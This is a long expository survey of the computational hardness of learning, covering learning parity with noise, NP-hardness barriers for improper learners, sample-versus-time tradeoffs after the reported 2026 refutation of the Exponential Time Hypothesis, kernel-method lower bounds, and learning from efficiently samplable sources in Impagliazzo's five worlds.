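With η = 0.1, a sum of fifty equations is right with probability of about 0.500007, which is hardly better than a coin flip.

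Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of finding the hidden string, or secret, under these conditions. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines it with uniform inputs, a uniform secret, and labels that each flip independently with probability η, where 0 < η < 1/2. The search version is to find the secret. The decision version is only to distinguish such data from data whose labels are all coin flips. The two versions are equivalent, in that a fast algorithm for either gives a fast algorithm for the other.

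The data contain enough information to identify the true parity, but finding it is difficult. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the true parity has error η on the noisy data and every other parity has error 1/2. With η = 0.1 and n = 1,000, uniform convergence guarantees with 99% confidence that the true parity has the lowest empirical risk after about 8,700 examples. Because the gap between 0.1 and 0.5 is so wide, even a rough solution to average-case ERM has to be the exact secret. One simple way to look for it is to pick n examples at random, hope that all their labels are right, solve the equations and test the answer on other examples. For n = 100, a batch is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, which a computer can manage easily, but for n = 1,000 the rate falls to about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries.

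Better algorithms exist, but none runs in close to polynomial time at a constant noise rate. Aggarwal and colleagues list running times of 2^(O(ηn)) for methods that need few examples, and 2^(O(n/log n)) for a method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that needs a very large number. Researchers generally conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The conjecture depends on the noise rate, because if η is only about (log n)/n, error-free batches are common and the simple method is fast.

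LPN is on the bottom row of the table because both the inputs and the target are random, but for this problem a random target is no easier than the worst one. Given examples for any hidden string a, one can pick a uniformly random string r and add the parity of r on each input to that input's label. The new labels follow the parity of a + r, which is uniformly random, with the same noise rate. An algorithm that succeeds on random targets will find a + r with its usual probability, and subtracting r gives a.

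Allowing improper learners does not make the problem easier either. Suppose a learner outputs an arbitrary program that predicts the noiseless parity with 10% error. We can find bit i of the secret by running the program on a random input and on the same input with bit i flipped, then adding the two predictions modulo 2. If both predictions are right, which happens at least 80% of the time, the result is aᵢ. A majority vote over many random inputs makes it reliable. This method needs an error below 25%, but a theorem of Goldreich and Levin extends the conclusion to programs that are only slightly better than guessing. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) uses the conjecture in this form, assuming that no fast algorithm can turn noisy examples into an efficient classifier with error at most 1/2 − ρ, for a stated margin ρ.

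Uniform inputs make proper learning of 3-term DNF easy at any fixed accuracy, but they do not make noisy parities easy to learn. The effect of random inputs depends on the class and the labels. Short formulas approximate a DNF formula well, while no parity approximates a different parity. Random label noise alone does not make learning hard, since halfspaces remain learnable with it under every distribution.

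For parities, drawn data do not seem to help the best known algorithms. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008) gives an agnostic learner that handles arbitrary input distributions and arbitrary wrong labels in time 2^(O(n/log n)), the same form of bound as for uniform inputs and random noise. In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) call noisy parity "a famous open problem" and show that several other basic problems about learning from uniform inputs reduce to it, so a fast algorithm for noisy parity would solve those too.

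### From arbitrary parities to random ones

The worst-case version of noisy parity, called the nearest codeword problem, allows any inputs and any pattern of errors up to a given rate. It is NP-hard for large enough error rates, but nobody has shown that this implies hardness for the average-case version, learning parity with noise (LPN). Replacing the target a with a + r, where r is random, randomises the target but not the inputs, which must also be random in LPN.

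Aggarwal and colleagues describe a method by Brakerski and others that randomises the inputs as well. It adds the inputs and, separately, the labels of w randomly chosen examples, modulo 2, to make a new example for the same secret. If w is around n/log n and the dataset is large and meets some mild conditions, the new inputs are close to uniform. But adding the labels also combines their errors. If a fraction (ln n)²/n of the original labels is wrong and w = n/ln n, each new label is right with probability only about 1/2 + 1/(2n²).

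The method therefore proves results only for LPN with extremely noisy labels, and it must assume that the nearest codeword problem is hard at an error rate of about (log n)²/n. This is barely above (log n)/n, a rate at which polynomial-time algorithms already solve the worst case.

Aggarwal and colleagues add up fewer examples, so the new inputs are no longer close to uniform, and require only that no fast algorithm can tell them from uniform ones. This gives hardness for LPN at much lower noise rates, including 1/√n, which is low enough for public-key encryption. But they need a new assumption about linear codes. A linear code is the set of all label strings that parities can produce on a given list of inputs, and its dual is the set of strings whose inner product with every string in the code is 0 modulo 2. The assumption is that for any pair of fast algorithms, there is a code on which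 the first fails to correct random errors and the second fails to distinguish noisy dual strings from random strings. This worst-case assumption is non-standard, and they know of no independent study of it. Whether the hardness of the nearest codeword problem alone would be enough is still open.

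## What NP-hardness can prove about learners that may output anything

No one has derived average-case hardness for parity with noise from a standard NP-hard problem. A similar gap exists for learning in general. Pitt and Valiant's reductions show that if NP ≠ RP, proper learners cannot learn some classes efficiently, but an improper learner can often avoid this difficulty. Does the same assumption make any class hard for improper learners?

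### If NP is easy, so is learning

ERM would be easy if RP = NP, just as finding consistent hypotheses would be easy if P = NP. The observation about ERM goes back to Pitt and Valiant. Suppose that every hypothesis in a class has a description of polynomial length, and that a fast program turns descriptions into circuits. Then "is there a description that starts with 0110 and makes at most k mistakes on S?" is an NP question, because the rest of the description is a certificate. If RP = NP, a fast randomised algorithm answers such questions. The learner can use it to build a complete description of the best hypothesis, one bit at a time. ERM is therefore efficient for the class, and the learner needs only as many examples as the VC dimension requires.

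Blanc and colleagues state this for classes they call NP-enumerable, where the program that turns descriptions into circuits may also use a solver for an NP problem. Almost every class that learning theorists study is NP-enumerable. RP ≠ NP is therefore the weakest assumption that could imply that these classes are hard to learn, and the ideal theorem would assume nothing more. The earlier hardness results for improper learners all made stronger assumptions, mostly from cryptography.

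A reduction that puts all the probability on polynomially many inputs, like the one from 3-colouring, cannot provide the ideal theorem, because an improper learner can memorise the labelled examples and output them as a lookup table. To prevent memorisation, the distribution has to cover far more inputs than a fast learner can store, so the reduction must describe it with a sampler, a circuit that turns random bits into labelled examples. The reduction must also label those examples correctly without having a solution to the NP problem.

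### The barrier of 2008

Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008) studied reductions of this kind in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*. They considered the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which is the easiest class to prove hard because a fast improper learner for it would also learn every class contained in it. If one-way functions exist, then no such learner exists. Whether P ≠ NP also rules out such a learner is an open question.

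Their answer refers to the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP with problems whose definitions alternate between "there is" and "for all". An NP question has a single "there is", as in "is there an assignment that satisfies this formula?" A second-level question adds a "for all", as in "is there a circuit with ten gates that agrees with this one on all inputs?" Complexity theorists generally believe that each level contains problems not found in the levels below it. A collapse to the second level would mean that further alternations add no new problems.

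| Reduction from an NP-complete problem to learning circuits | Consequence if one exists |
|---|---|
| Karp reduction: turns an instance into one sampler, whose labels follow some small circuit exactly when the answer is "yes" | The hierarchy collapses to the second level |
| Truth-table reduction: asks several such yes-or-no questions, all fixed in advance, and combines the answers | The same |
| Non-adaptive black-box reduction: fixes all its samplers in advance, and uses the learner's hypotheses only by running them on inputs also fixed in advance | The same |
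| Turing reduction with a constant number of rounds, in which later samplers may depend on earlier hypotheses | Any NP problem that is hard on average yields a one-way function |

The last consequence is not implausible, but proving it would be a major advance in cryptography, since nobody knows how to turn average-case hardness in NP into a one-way function. The theorem does not cover reductions with an unlimited number of rounds. As far as Applebaum and colleagues knew, every earlier NP-hardness proof for learning used a Karp reduction.

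The idea of the proof is to replace the learner with an algorithm that does no learning. Suppose the reduction turns a formula z into a sampler. On random bits r, the sampler outputs an input C₁(r) and a label C₂(r). Suppose also that some fast algorithm can invert C₁, meaning that it takes an input x and finds bits r′ with C₁(r′) = x. Then here is a way to predict the label of x:

1. Find r′ with C₁(r′) = x.
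2. Output C₂(r′).

The bits r′ may differ from the bits that produced x, but if the labels are a function of the inputs, both give the same label. The inverter only needs to work on most inputs the sampler produces, because the predictor's inputs come from the same distribution. If the labels are not a function of the inputs, testing the predictor on fresh draws from the sampler shows that its predictions are poor.

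This predictor works like a lookup table for a source too large to store. The reduction must work with any accurate hypothesis, including this one, so the reduction and the inverter together decide whether z is satisfiable. If SAT is hard, then some of these samplers must be hard to invert.

That is weaker than an ordinary one-way function, because the hard sampler may exist only for certain formulas z that nobody knows how to find. But if SAT is hard on average, drawing z at random gives an ordinary one-way function. Applebaum and colleagues prove a stronger result for reductions that make all their queries in advance. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short proofs that a fast verifier could check by sending random challenges, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Their results also cover agnostic learning.

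These results do not rule out that P ≠ NP implies hardness of learning. If one-way functions exist, then learning is hard and the implication is trivially true. The results also do not apply to every worst-case assumption. Applebaum and colleagues observe that if discrete logarithms are hard to compute in the worst case, then circuits are hard to learn.

They also prove a partial converse. If a problem has the zero-knowledge protocol or the weak one-way functions that their theorems derive from a reduction, its hardness makes learning hard even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may ask for the label of any input it chooses. So with these proof methods, showing hardness for some unknown distribution is no easier than showing it for the uniform one.

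### A class built from satisfiability

Seventeen years later, Blanc and colleagues proved hardness for improper learners assuming RP ≠ NP, by limiting the number of examples as well as the running time. Blumer and colleagues had asked in 1989 whether a learner might have to trade one for the other. In 2000, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron gave the first such tradeoff, constructing a class of small VC dimension for which, under cryptographic assumptions, fast learners need many more examples than slow ones. All such tradeoffs before the work of Blanc and colleagues relied on cryptographic or average-case assumptions.

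Their class has one function f_φ for each logical formula φ with n variables. If φ is satisfiable, the definition uses its alphabetically first satisfying assignment, written as a string of n bits. An error-correcting code stretches this string to cn bits, for some constant c, so that a fast decoder can recover the original even if a small constant fraction ε* of the encoded bits are wrong. The input to f_φ is a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ and φ is satisfiable, the label is bit i of the encoded assignment. Otherwise, the label is 0.

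For example, the first assignment that satisfies

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)

is 010. With a toy code that repeats each bit three times, the encoded string is 000111000. The function for this formula therefore gives label 1 at positions 4, 5 and 6 of φ, and 0 on every other input.

The VC dimension of the class is 1. If two inputs name different formulas, no function in the class labels both of them 1. If they both name φ, then f_φ gives them one pair of labels and every other function labels both 0, so at most two of the four possible labellings occur.

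A learner with unlimited time needs few examples. If one has label 1, the learner reads φ from the input, searches all 2ⁿ assignments for the first that satisfies φ, and outputs f_φ exactly. Otherwise, it outputs the function that is always 0. For any number of variables, 90 examples are enough to get error at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, because if more than 5% of inputs had label 1, the chance of drawing none of them in 90 examples would be below 1%.

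With more examples, a fast learner can also succeed by storing every input it has seen with label 1 and answering 0 on the rest. The target gives label 1 to at most cn inputs, so a number of examples proportional to n/ε brings the error down to ε. This learner collects pieces of a satisfying assignment from the labels instead of searching for one.

### Turning the learner into a SAT solver

The lower bound concerns fast learners that see too few examples to memorise the code. Suppose some learner reaches error ε* from m examples in time t. To decide whether φ is satisfiable:

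1. Pick m random positions between 1 and cn.
2. Go through all 2^m ways of labelling these positions with 0s and 1s. For each, give the labelled examples to the learner.
3. Evaluate the learner's hypothesis at all cn positions of φ and decode the resulting string.
4. Answer "yes" if any decoded string satisfies φ, and "no" otherwise.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the labellings agrees with f_φ. The learner's guarantee applies to that labelling, so with high probability the learner's hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε* of the positions. The decoder corrects these errors and returns a satisfying assignment. If φ is unsatisfiable, no string can pass the check. The hypothesis may be any program, because the algorithm only runs it.

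The code makes an approximate answer sufficient. Without it, a hypothesis that was right on 99% of the positions could give an assignment with one wrong bit in a hundred, which might not satisfy the formula.

The procedure takes 2^m · t steps, up to polynomial factors. With 1,000 variables and 20 examples, there are about a million labellings to try. If m is at most a constant times log n, then 2^m is polynomial in n, and a polynomial-time learner would put SAT in RP. So if RP ≠ NP, no learner that uses O(log n) examples runs in polynomial time. The argument cannot extend to m proportional to n, because the memorising learner is fast there.

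This gives the missing converse to Pitt and Valiant's observation. Together, they show that RP = NP if and only if every NP-enumerable class has a polynomial-time learner that uses a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. The result is stronger than this equivalence requires, because the VC dimension is 1 for every n, so no function of it, however fast-growing, gives the learner enough examples.

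Each target f_φ is simple. A decision tree of size proportional to n computes it by comparing the input formula with φ and looking up a bit. The hardness comes from finding that tree. The result is weaker than a claim that the class is hard to learn, because the class is easy to learn from polynomially many examples.

### Why the barrier does not apply

The SAT algorithm prepares all its examples in advance and uses the hypotheses only by running them, so it is a non-adaptive black-box reduction. Yet it does not collapse the polynomial hierarchy, because it works only for learners that see few examples.

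In the framework of Applebaum and colleagues, the reduction must supply a source of labelled examples, not just one batch. Blanc and colleagues supply many sources, none of which has to follow a function in the class. It is enough for one source to produce a batch of m examples that happens to agree with f_φ. A learner that sees only this batch must do as well as if the data came from f_φ.

The inversion trick cannot replace such a learner, because it works from the source rather than the batch. Outside the batch, it would reproduce the source's made-up labels, and the resulting string would usually not decode to a satisfying assignment. The reduction also fails for a learner with many more than m examples, because those examples would include the same made-up labels.

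### Uniform inputs

On uniformly random inputs, the class described above is trivial to learn, because the formula in a random input is almost never φ and so always answering 0 is accurate. Blanc and colleagues modify the construction so that the lower bound applies even to learners that need to succeed only on uniform inputs. The upper bounds still come from learners that work for every distribution.

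The 3-colouring reduction needs a new input distribution for each graph. With uniform inputs, the NP-hard instance can be encoded only in the labels, so the modified class is hard to learn even under one fixed, known input distribution, assuming only RP ≠ NP. This is still a worst-case result about targets, because SAT may be hard only for rare formulas, and a learner could do well on nearly all targets. As before, the result applies only when examples are scarce.

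Blanc and colleagues prove a similar result for online learning, in which the learner predicts labels one at a time and tries to make few mistakes. If RP ≠ NP, there are classes for which no fast algorithm can come close to the smallest possible number of mistakes.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

If RP ≠ NP, fast learning needs more than O(log n) examples, while the memorising learner uses O(n). To close this gap, Blanc and colleagues assumed the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that even randomised algorithms for 3SAT need 2^(δn) time for some constant δ > 0. The procedure above takes about 2^m · t steps, so if m is a small enough fraction of n, t must be exponential in n. On this assumption, increasing the number of examples by a constant factor, from δ′n to O(n), cuts the running time from exponential to linear.

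OpenAI's disproof of the hypothesis, announced in October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, removed this assumption. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. It too has a proof in Lean. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles formulas with at most k literals per clause, for any fixed k, in time

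2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. It also contradicts the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), according to which the time needed for k-SAT approaches 2ⁿ as k increases. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Mazor and Pass have since found a self-contained proof of 18 pages.

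The improvement appears extremely slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of the same general design give no gain on 3SAT below about 2^6000 variables. SAT is therefore as hard as before for any formula that fits in a computer. But the lower bounds are theorems about growth as n increases, and those that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

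### Which tradeoffs survive

As Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can still have true consequences, but for the class built from 3SAT, the new algorithm directly disproves one of them. A learner that has seen one example with label 1 can read φ, use the algorithm to find the first satisfying assignment one variable at a time, and output f_φ. It therefore needs only a constant number of examples for fixed accuracy, and its running time is no longer exponential in n. That running time is still far from polynomial, so polynomial-time learners may still need a number of examples proportional to n, though nobody has proved this from an assumption that hasn't been disproved.

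Weaker assumptions give slightly weaker bounds. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. They show that it is equivalent to 3SAT having no 2^(n^(1−ε))-time algorithm for any constant ε > 0, and that the randomised versions are equivalent too. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because the exponent n log log n / √log n is larger than n^(1−ε) once n is large. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests an even weaker assumption, that 3SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^c) time for some constant c between 0 and 1.

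Putting each of these into the bound of 2^m · t shows how many examples a polynomial-time learner needs. For the class built from 3SAT with n variables:

| Assumption, for randomised algorithms | Examples a polynomial-time learner needs | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| RP ≠ NP | More than any constant times log n | Open |
| 3SAT needs more than 2^(n^c) time for some c < 1 | At least a constant times n^c | Open |
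| Satisfiability Hypothesis | More than n^(1−ε), for every ε > 0 | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | At least a constant times n | False |

Most of the tradeoff between running time and number of examples therefore remains. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds for randomised algorithms, fast learners need almost n examples, while slow learners need only a constant number.

Blanc and colleagues also gave a more ambitious version, in which fast learners need on the order of p(n) examples for any chosen polynomial p, such as n³, while slow ones still need only a constant number. It assumes that some problems a nondeterministic machine can solve in p(n) steps take 2^(Ω(p(n))) steps on a randomised one. That assumption is also false. Fortnow credits Subercaseaux with the observation that the new algorithm simulates any T steps of a nondeterministic Turing machine in time 2^(O(T (log log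 T)³ / √log T)), where the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of T. A weaker assumption, with 2^(p(n)^(1−ε)) steps, would restore nearly the whole gap. The Satisfiability Hypothesis does not directly imply it, because exhaustive search solves a formula of length n in about 2ⁿ steps, far fewer than the 2^(n^2.9) that the assumption could require when p(n) = n³.

Another option is to build the class from a different NP problem. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not help with Subset Sum, the problem of choosing, from n given integers, some that add up to a target. The best known methods take roughly 2^(n/2) time. A solution is a string of n bits, so the same construction gives a class that fast learners can learn from O(n) examples. If Subset Sum requires 2^(δn) time, even for randomised algorithms, then fast learners also need at least a constant times n examples. The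 sharp tradeoff then holds, with n now the number of integers.

### Quadratic lower bounds for kernel methods

SETH also supported lower bounds for fitting problems that can be solved in polynomial time. A kernel support vector machine (SVM) classifies a point by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−C·‖x − x′‖²), which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. Fitting the weights takes only polynomial time because the problem is convex. But n examples have about n² pairwise similarities, and with millions of examples even quadratic time is slow.

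Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) showed in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* that if SETH is true, no algorithm can solve this problem to high accuracy in n^(2−δ) time for any constant δ > 0. They proved similar bounds for kernel ridge regression, kernel principal component analysis and training the last layer of a neural network.

The proof goes through the Orthogonal Vectors problem: given two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, is there a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same place? A SAT formula becomes such a problem if we split its variables into two halves. Every assignment to one half gives a vector with one entry per clause, which is 1 if that half leaves the clause unsatisfied. In an example from *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026), the formula is

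(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

Setting the x variables to 0 and 1 leaves only the first clause unsatisfied and gives the vector 100. Setting the y variables to 1 and 0 gives 011. These vectors have no 1 in the same position, so the two halves together satisfy the formula. With N variables, each list has 2^(N/2) vectors, so an algorithm that solves Orthogonal Vectors in much less than quadratic time would solve SAT in much less than 2^N time.

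For the SVM, Backurs and colleagues use the related problem of deciding whether some vector in one list differs from some vector in another in fewer than t places. They fit three SVMs, one to each list and one to both lists together, with label 1 for the first list and −1 for the second. If every pair is far apart, the similarities between the lists are almost 0, and the optimal value of the joint problem is almost exactly the sum of the optimal values of the other two. If there is a close pair, the joint value differs more from that sum.

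The disturbance is tiny, so the reduction requires the optimal value to a relative accuracy finer than 1/n^k for every constant k. Prediction rarely requires such accuracy. Backurs and colleagues say that stochastic gradient descent avoids quadratic running time by computing a less accurate answer, and that their bounds do not rule out faster algorithms on well-behaved data, such as data with low-dimensional structure. The theorem is therefore not evidence that learning from typical random data takes quadratic time.

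SETH is false, so the bounds no longer follow from it, but the new SAT algorithms do not make kernel methods faster. The bounds now depend on assuming directly that Orthogonal Vectors needs almost quadratic time. Researchers still use this conjecture. For example, *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (November 2026) derives lower bounds from it.

The refutation does not cover SETH for formulas with clauses of any length, which is how Backurs and colleagues informally stated the hypothesis. The new algorithms work only when clause length has a fixed limit, and Brunner and colleagues confirm that the version for unlimited clauses is still open. Splitting the variables works for such formulas too, so this version still implies that Orthogonal Vectors has no algorithm that is much faster than quadratic in n and polynomial in the dimension. But it does not give hardness for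 vectors whose dimension is only slightly above log n, the setting of the original theorems. That required first reducing the number of clauses, and no suitable method exists when clauses can be arbitrarily long. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* recovers a quadratic bound for dimensions slightly above (log n)², but from a new assumption.

Recent experience is a reason for caution about all such conjectures. In October 2026, according to Gasarch, Anthropic also refuted the conjecture that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, needs essentially quadratic time. Gasarch had noted two years earlier that 3SUM has no counterpart to the theorem that SAT is NP-complete, so a faster algorithm would have far less sweeping consequences than P = NP. The new algorithm runs in O(n^1.9992) time, which for a million numbers means about 1% fewer steps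 than quadratic time, before constant factors. A similar algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would remove the remaining basis for the kernel bounds, but it would not make an SVM noticeably quicker to fit.

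## Learning when the data source must itself be efficient

PAC learning requires a distribution-free learner to run in polynomial time but sets no time limit on the process that supplies the data. Even a single draw from the distribution may take exponential time. Impagliazzo objected to such assumptions in 1995, writing that real life is presumably "not so adversarial that it would solve intractable problems" just to make trouble for us. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc and colleagues connect this objection with the strong Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can efficiently simulate any physical process. If the thesis is true, every distribution that occurs in practice is efficiently samplable, and a hard dataset that no efficient process could generate is irrelevant to practical learning.

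### Samplers that store a hard dataset

The datasets in the NP-hardness proofs easily meet this requirement. The reduction from 3-colouring turns a graph with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges into 1,100 examples of 101 bits each, counting the label. A circuit can store the whole list, about 111,000 bits, and use eleven random bits to choose an entry. Eleven bits have 2,048 possible values, so some examples must be listed more than once, but each has probability at least 1/2,048. A learner with error bound ε below 1/2,048 therefore still has to fit every example. So unless NP = RP, 3-term DNF has no fast proper learner, even if a small circuit must be able to sample the distribution. By the same argument, properly learning halfspaces with imperfect labels also remains hard under this restriction.

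An improper learner can still memorise such data. A circuit of size s can store only about s/n strings of n bits, so memorising can fail on data from a small sampler only if the sampler does more than draw from a stored list. Blanc and colleagues construct a class of functions for which memorising works for every small sampler.

### Sets that a small circuit can only memorise

The construction uses a set H of n-bit strings that is very hard to sample from. A distribution D misses H, with parameters ε and k, if we can remove k points from H so that D puts probability less than ε on the rest. H is evasive if every distribution that a small circuit can sample misses it, for some k not much larger than the circuit's size. The definition has to ignore k points because a circuit can always store a few members of H and output only those.

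A random set is evasive. We include each n-bit string in H independently with probability δ, where δ is at most ε/2. For any fixed distribution D, at most k strings have probability 1/k or more, and we can ignore those. D spreads the rest of its probability thinly over many strings, so H is likely to contain only about a fraction δ of that remainder, and the chance that H contains more than ε of D's probability this way is at most e^(−εk/6). There are at most s^(O(s+n)) circuits of size s, so if k is a large enough multiple of (s log s)/ε, the failure probabilities for all these circuits sum to less than 1, and some H evades them all. Such a set can still be very large. For n = 200 and δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it has about 2¹⁰⁰ members.

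The class of all functions that give label 0 to every input outside H and arbitrary labels to the members of H has VC dimension equal to the size of H. A distribution-free learner for this class therefore needs exponentially many examples, even for an error of 0.1, because D might be uniform over H, where the labels it has seen give no information about the others.

If a small circuit samples D, memorising is enough. A learner that answers 0 on every input it has not seen can be wrong only on unseen members of H. Apart from the k most likely members, these have total probability below ε. A member with probability p adds p(1 − p)^m to the expected error after m examples, and this is never more than 1/(em), where e is about 2.718. The expected error is therefore at most

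ε + k/(em)

With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and a million examples, that is about 1.4%. In general, a number of examples proportional to (s log s)/ε² is enough. The VC dimension gives a correct lower bound for distribution-free learning, but that bound relies on a distribution nobody could sample.

Small circuits cannot compute most of the functions in this example's class, so an efficient source could not label the data either. Blanc and colleagues therefore prove a second result, about targets that small circuits can compute. It needs an evasive set H with more than polynomially many members and a fast membership test. The labels inside H come from a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and is quick to compute, but which no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random function by querying it. If the inputs are uniform on H, efficiently predicting the labels of unseen members would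 break the pseudorandom function. If a small circuit samples the inputs, memorising works as before. This class takes more than polynomial time to learn in the distribution-free model but only polynomial time when the source is samplable.

Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. The existence of evasive sets with a fast membership test is a new conjecture, and proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. The evidence for it is that such sets exist relative to a random oracle, meaning when every algorithm and circuit can look up values of one shared random function. An earlier oracle construction by Xiao also separated the two kinds of learning, but one-way functions do not exist relative to that oracle, so it is weak evidence for a separation if cryptography is possible. Random oracles give better evidence, although some statements that hold relative to them are false without them.

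The benefit of samplability can also disappear abruptly as the sampler grows. For any s of at least n, Blanc and colleagues give a class that takes polynomially many examples to learn if the sampler has size s, but exponentially many if the sampler may be larger by a factor of about n log s. A learner that relies on an efficient source may therefore need to know quite precisely how efficient it is.

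### One program for every input length

Storing a hard dataset in a circuit does not explain where the hard graph came from. Each new graph requires a new circuit, and finding a suitable graph might itself be infeasible. A stricter requirement is that one fixed program must set up the source for every input length n. Such a program cannot contain a hard graph for each n, so it has to generate one from random bits. The learner then receives examples from that graph's dataset.

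If the data source must be efficient, the hardness of learning becomes a question of average-case complexity. The learner's whole sample is the output of an efficient random process, and finding a 3-term formula that fits it is an NP search problem. Proper learning is hard for such a source only if the process generates hard instances reasonably often, and P ≠ NP alone does not imply that any efficient process does.

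*Inaccessible Entropy II* (2021) restates a theorem of Impagliazzo and Levin that if some NP problem is hard on average for a samplable distribution, then some NP problem is hard on average for uniformly random inputs. An elaborate sampler is therefore not needed to make NP as a whole hard on average. But the theorem changes the problem along with the distribution, so it does not show that a particular learning problem stays hard when its inputs become uniform.

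Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that are consistent with what we can prove about NP and cryptography. Nanashima (2023), in *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland*, defines them as follows:

| World | Problems in NP | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All are easy, even in the worst case | No one-way functions |
| Heuristica | Some are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | No one-way functions |
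| Pessiland | Some are hard on average | No one-way functions |
| Minicrypt | Some are hard on average | One-way functions, but no public-key encryption |
| Cryptomania | Some are hard on average | Public-key encryption |

The last two worlds have one-way functions, so they have problems that are hard on average. In one such problem, which Bogdanov and Trevisan explain in their survey *Average-Case Complexity*, an algorithm is given f(x) for a one-way function f and a random x, and must find an input that f maps to the same value. Most people who rely on encryption assume that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out the other four worlds. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still describes deriving the average-case hardness of NP from its worst-case hardness as a central open problem.

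### Learning in Pessiland

Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved in 1993 that if one-way functions do not exist, every class of efficiently computable functions is learnable on average. This means that a fast learner predicts well when efficient programs draw both the target and the inputs. Learning is therefore easy in this sense in Pessiland, where NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist.

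Goldberg and colleagues explain a version of the argument for uniform inputs. It uses a function that takes m inputs and the random bits used to choose a target f, and outputs the inputs followed by their labels f(x₁), …, f(xₘ). If choosing the target takes 1,000 random bits, each input has 100 bits, and m is 2,000, the function turns 201,000 random bits into 202,000 bits, so its output cannot be uniformly random. If one-way functions do not exist, some fast test can distinguish this output from truly random bits, in the sense that its probability of answering "yes" differs between the two by at least 1/p for some polynomial p.

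The test can be turned into a predictor. Replace the true labels with coin flips, one at a time from the end of the list. By the time all m labels are random, the test's probability of answering "yes" has changed by at least 1/p, which is an average of 1/(mp) for each replacement. To predict the label of a new input:

1. Put the new input at a random position i in a list of m examples.
2. Keep the true labels before position i, and use coin flips from position i onwards.
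3. Run the test. If its answer is the one that true labels make more likely, predict the coin flip at position i. Otherwise, predict the opposite.

The prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2mp), which is only 50.0025% when m = 2,000 and p = 10. To get accurate predictions and handle inputs from any samplable distribution, Blum et al. used a different argument, based on inverting a suitable function.

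The converse is also true. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, and no fast learner can predict a pseudorandom function with a random key. Otherwise we could distinguish the function from a truly random one by training the learner on the function's values at random inputs and checking its prediction on a fresh input. The learner would be right half the time on a truly random function and noticeably more often on a pseudorandom one. Apart from a technicality about which input lengths are secure, learning all small circuits on average is therefore possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Nanashima extends the equivalence to harder tasks, including average-case agnostic learning and learning from a source that changes over time, even when the learner does not know the distributions involved.

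### Learning in Heuristica

The assumption that NP is easy on average has a much stronger consequence. In 2021 Hirahara and Nanashima proved that it gives a fast agnostic learner for polynomial-size circuits under every distribution that a small circuit can sample. The learner works for every target, even though the assumption is only about average cases.

The proof uses compression. Suppose we have 20,000 labelled examples. If the labels are coin flips, describing them takes about 20,000 bits on top of what the inputs require. If a circuit with a 5,000-bit description produces the labels, 5,000 bits and a little overhead are enough. An algorithm that estimates how far a string can be compressed can therefore distinguish the two cases, and the label-replacement argument turns the distinction into a prediction. (For the agnostic version, it is enough that the labels are correlated with some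 small circuit.)

Two further facts make this work for every target. First, an earlier theorem of Hirahara shows that if NP is easy on average, a fast algorithm can estimate, up to a small error, how compressible any string is when the program that reproduces it has a time limit. Second, samplable inputs compress almost as well with a time limit as without one. The gap is at most about the length of the sampler's description, so with enough examples it is too small to obscure the difference between random and structured labels.

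For halfspaces with imperfect labels, proper learning could therefore be hard while improper learning is easy. In Heuristica, NP is hard in the worst case, so a small circuit can store a dataset on which no fast proper learner always succeeds. Yet an improper learner could predict almost as well as the best halfspace on that dataset and on any other samplable source. So unless someone rules out Heuristica, the NP-hardness of proper learning does not imply that prediction is hard, even for data from small samplers.

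The theorem requires NP to be easy on average in an errorless sense, meaning that the algorithm may give up on a few inputs but must never give a wrong answer. Nanashima presents evidence that this condition and the restriction to samplable sources are both hard to remove. For each, there are oracles relative to which the conclusion fails without it. Almost all known reductions work relative to every oracle, so dropping either condition would require a new kind of proof.

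### How close Pessiland is to disappearing

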